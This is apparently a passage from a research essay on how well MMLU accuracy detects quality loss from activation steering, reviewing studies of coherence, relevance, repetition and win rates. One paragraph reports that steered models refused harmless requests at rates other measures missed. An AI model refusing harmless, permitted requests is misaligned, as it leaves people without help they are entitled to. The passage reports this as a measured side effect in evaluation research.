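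A little algebra shows why the link weakens as scores approach 100%. Let V be the variance of the models' true accuracies and E the variance that comes from testing them on a limited number of questions. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + E)).

Suppose a test has 500 questions and the models' true accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. If the models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance in true accuracy (V) is 100, the variance from sampling error (E) is about 4.8, and the observed correlation is 0.78. If they average 95% with a standard deviation of 1 point, V is 1, E is about 0.95, and the observed correlation falls to 0.57.

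This calculation favors the test because it assumes that the true correlation stays at 0.8. When every model knows nearly all the answers, users are more likely to choose between them for other reasons, such as tone or length. Faulty answer keys also matter more when scores are near the maximum. If about 6.5% of a test's questions contain errors, as Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, a model may gain the last few points by agreeing with the faulty keys.

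Harder tests delay the problem, though perhaps not for long. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2%, but scores rose quickly with later models.

A large gap in accuracy is still evidence of a difference in quality on open-ended tasks. If one model gets 60% on a broad test and another gets 94%, the second is probably also better at writing and giving advice. But a two-point gap between leading models gives a user little reason to prefer one over the other.

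### Why altering a model is a different case

Accuracy and ratings probably correlate across models because greater size and better training tend to improve both knowledge and writing. A steering vector doesn't tend to improve both, so it could make all of a model's letters colder in tone without changing any of its MMLU answers. Comparisons between models can't rule this out.

Wolf and colleagues nevertheless expect their bound on helpfulness to be relevant to tasks with no correct answer, because a random deviation from the model's original distribution should reduce performance "proportionally to the size of the deviation".

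A simple case shows how this can fail. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good summaries of an article. Before steering, it writes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Steering reverses these probabilities. A standard measure of how far the distribution has moved is

deviation = ½ Σ |P_r(a) − P₀(a)|,

where P₀ and P_r are the probabilities before and after steering. The deviation here is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, but a reader gets an equally good summary either way. An evaluator who had named the first summary as the correct answer would record a fall in helpfulness from 0.9 to 0.1.

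In general, if a grader gives every answer a score, then

change in expected score ≤ deviation × (highest score − lowest score),

whether the change is a gain or a loss. A small deviation therefore guarantees a small loss of quality. A large deviation guarantees nothing, because the loss could be anything from zero to the maximum.

The theorem puts an upper limit on how probable an answer can remain under strong steering, so it gives a minimum for the deviation that steering causes. When a task has no correct answer, that minimum doesn't imply any loss of quality.

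Wolf and colleagues could fairly reply that they are talking about random deviations, and that steering is unlikely to replace one good summary with another every time. Suppose a model has ten plausible next words. Under very strong random noise, it will pick a good one one time in ten if only one is right, as on a factual question, but eight times in ten if eight would do, as in a summary.

But a summary contains many such choices. With an 80% chance of a good word each time, the model would get through 20 words without a bad one only about 1% of the time. Small changes can also add up. If steering moves 1% of the probability at every token, it can move up to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over a 100-token summary, but only 1% for a single-letter answer. Strong random noise should therefore ruin a summary, as Wolf and colleagues expect, but we can't tell from the size of the deviation or the loss on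 MMLU how far quality falls under weaker steering.

### When the damage is large

In practice, strong steering often makes text worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier research in which high steering strengths degraded text quality. The same research found that a vector can work on average but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, so an average can hide answers that got much worse.

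Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured accuracy and text quality on the same answers. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a description of a behaviour, it generates examples with and without that behaviour and finds the model's internal features that distinguish them. They steered two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions in writing. GPT-4o-mini then rated the coherence of each answer from 1 to 5.

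| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unaltered | 64.1% | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B | Asked for the behaviour in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B | Steered | 46.3% | 2.2 |
| Llama 70B | Unaltered | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | Asked for the behaviour in the prompt | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | Steered | 73.4% | 3.9 |

Steering lowered accuracy and coherence on both models. Asking for the same behaviours in the prompt lowered neither, so the behaviours were not the cause. Coherence fell somewhat more than accuracy. On the smaller model, steering removed about 45% of the accuracy above the 25% guessing rate and about 65% of the coherence above the lowest rating.

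The behaviours that reduced accuracy the most also tended to reduce coherence the most. The smaller model still got 60.8% of the questions right when steered to be concise. Steering it to be educational and accessible cut accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing, and coherence to 1.7. Steering it to be funny cut accuracy to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4.

For single answers, the correlation between coherence and correctness was only 0.30. This understates the link, because each answer is either right or wrong, which limits how high the correlation can go. If half of the answers were incoherent and 33% of those were right, while 80% of the coherent ones were right, the correlation would be only 0.47. In the study, answers with coherence near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and answers rated 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. Coherence therefore predicts the accuracy of a large group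 of answers fairly well, even though it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

Some of the agreement comes from the marking rule. Sprejer and colleagues asked for the final choice in a special tag and counted any answer without the tag as wrong. If steering had left the smaller model's knowledge untouched but made it omit the tag 28% of the time, its accuracy would still have fallen by the full 18 points. The researchers found that answers without the tag were usually also incoherent, so they would have been of little use. But an evaluator who measured accuracy from the model's probabilities for the four answer letters might have found a much smaller drop.

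The study covers one tool at one strength, the vendor's recommended setting, and judges coherence only on answers to exam questions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended answers as well. They compared three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion:

- uniform steering adds the same vector at every token;
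- target steering changes only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and moves them to a fixed point on the right side;
- mirror steering changes the same tokens, but by an amount that depends on how far each one is from the boundary.

They ran the steered models on MMLU and on two tests that use judge models. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, which a judge scores from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 50% means no overall loss.

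Without steering, Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. At the strengths the researchers selected for each method, the results were:

| Steering method | MMLU, steered towards honesty | MMLU, steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | About 69% | About 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The other two tests gave similar results. Mirror steering did best on all three, while uniform steering lowered all three scores, as did target steering when the researchers steered towards honesty. They describe MMLU as the most sensitive of the three. In these experiments, MMLU alone would have been enough to reveal the serious damage.

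Target steering hurt Llama's performance because ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept correcting tokens that needed no correction. This didn't happen on Qwen, where target steering towards honesty lowered the MMLU score by at most about 0.6 points. A method that alters ordinary text as widely as this one did on Llama is likely to harm both exam answers and essays.

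### When the measures disagree

Text can be fluent and still be a worse answer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of tests, and applies it to 23 methods meant to bring a chosen concept into a model's answers, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. The tests used two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for whether they addressed the request.

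A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, lowered the smaller model's fluency by only 0.07 but its relevance by 0.48. Some loss of relevance is natural when a model has to mention an unrelated concept, but prompting for the same concepts lowered relevance by only 0.11, though it also brought them in less strongly. An evaluator who checked only fluency would have missed most of the loss.

An average over many tests can also hide a large loss on one of them. Yang and colleagues average 11 measures of side effects with equal weights. A loss of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 2 is 24% of the scale, but if the other ten measures don't change, it adds only about 0.02 to the average. The average can therefore barely change even when the model leaves users' questions unanswered.

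The methods' rankings differed from measure to measure, so a developer who chose a method by its MMLU score might not get the one that best preserved fluency or relevance. Noise in the judge's individual scores is unlikely to explain much of this, because each method's averages for fluency and relevance cover thousands of answers. The rankings agreed better on the larger model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model already failed many of the harder questions, so steering could do little further damage there. A test that is too hard for a model can therefore fail to show damage.

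The rate at which steered models refused harmless requests differed most from the other measures, and its correlations with most of the other rankings were weak or negative. The MMLU score in particular can't register these refusals, because Yang and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities of the listed answers.

Herbster and colleagues found other kinds of damage that a single exam question would be unlikely to reveal. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, uniform steering towards compassion made Llama increasingly repetitive. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. With stronger steering than in those conversations, the average reply to a single message grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

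Their last experiment, on steering away from abusive language, suggests that replies can also score well for coherence while being less useful. With uniform steering at a strength of 3, a judge gave the replies 90.5 out of 100 for coherence, but the steered model's win rate on AlpacaEval against the unsteered model was only 6%. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers steered layer 26 for the coherence score and layer 29 for the win rate.

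A win rate measures how often the judge prefers the steered answers, not by how much, so a win rate of 6% doesn't mean that the answers lost 94% of their value. If every steered answer were slightly worse than the original and the judge always noticed, the win rate would be zero. Comparing the steered model with the original can therefore make a small but consistent loss look large, while an accuracy test may miss it entirely.

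### Does steering act like random noise?

The SteerScope results give some reason to doubt Wolf and colleagues' assumption that steering only adds random noise on questions unrelated to the behaviour. If the assumption held, losses on MMLU might give a rough idea of the damage on other tasks.

Several steering methods slightly raised scores at low strengths. Noise could explain this, since it can raise the average probability of a correct answer on questions a model usually gets wrong. But noise should have the same average effect when the steering direction is reversed, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite.

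Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the vectors for MMLU on the smaller model, and some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses. This suggests that the vectors interacted with something the model uses to answer the questions, perhaps because concepts overlap inside the model. The result is evidence against the gains being purely random noise, but it doesn't show how much of the effect was systematic. The test covered only one benchmark and one model, and only some methods showed the effect.

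When steering has systematic effects, accuracy is a less reliable guide to the model's other behaviour. A vector could push a model towards the correct options on MMLU and also towards writing stiff or evasive letters. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, steering had systematic side effects on the model's opinions at strengths that barely changed MMLU accuracy.

### How much a passing score rules out

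A steep fall in accuracy is a good reason to reject an altered model. In the studies above, such falls usually came with incoherent text, lower judge scores or lost comparisons. Unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret, because slight damage is less likely than severe damage to lower it.

Suppose 20% of the steered models a developer tries have severe damage, 30% have slight damage and 50% have none. Suppose also that an MMLU check flags 95% of the severe cases, 20% of the slight ones and 5% of the undamaged ones. These numbers are invented, but they fit the general pattern.

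| Damage | Share before the check | Share among models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% | 1% |
| Slight | 30% | 33% |
| None | 50% | 66% |

Passing the check almost rules out severe damage, but slight damage remains about as likely as before. Damage that is slight overall may still affect something a particular user cares about. For someone who uses the model to write condolence letters, a change of tone could matter more than a ten-point difference on MMLU.
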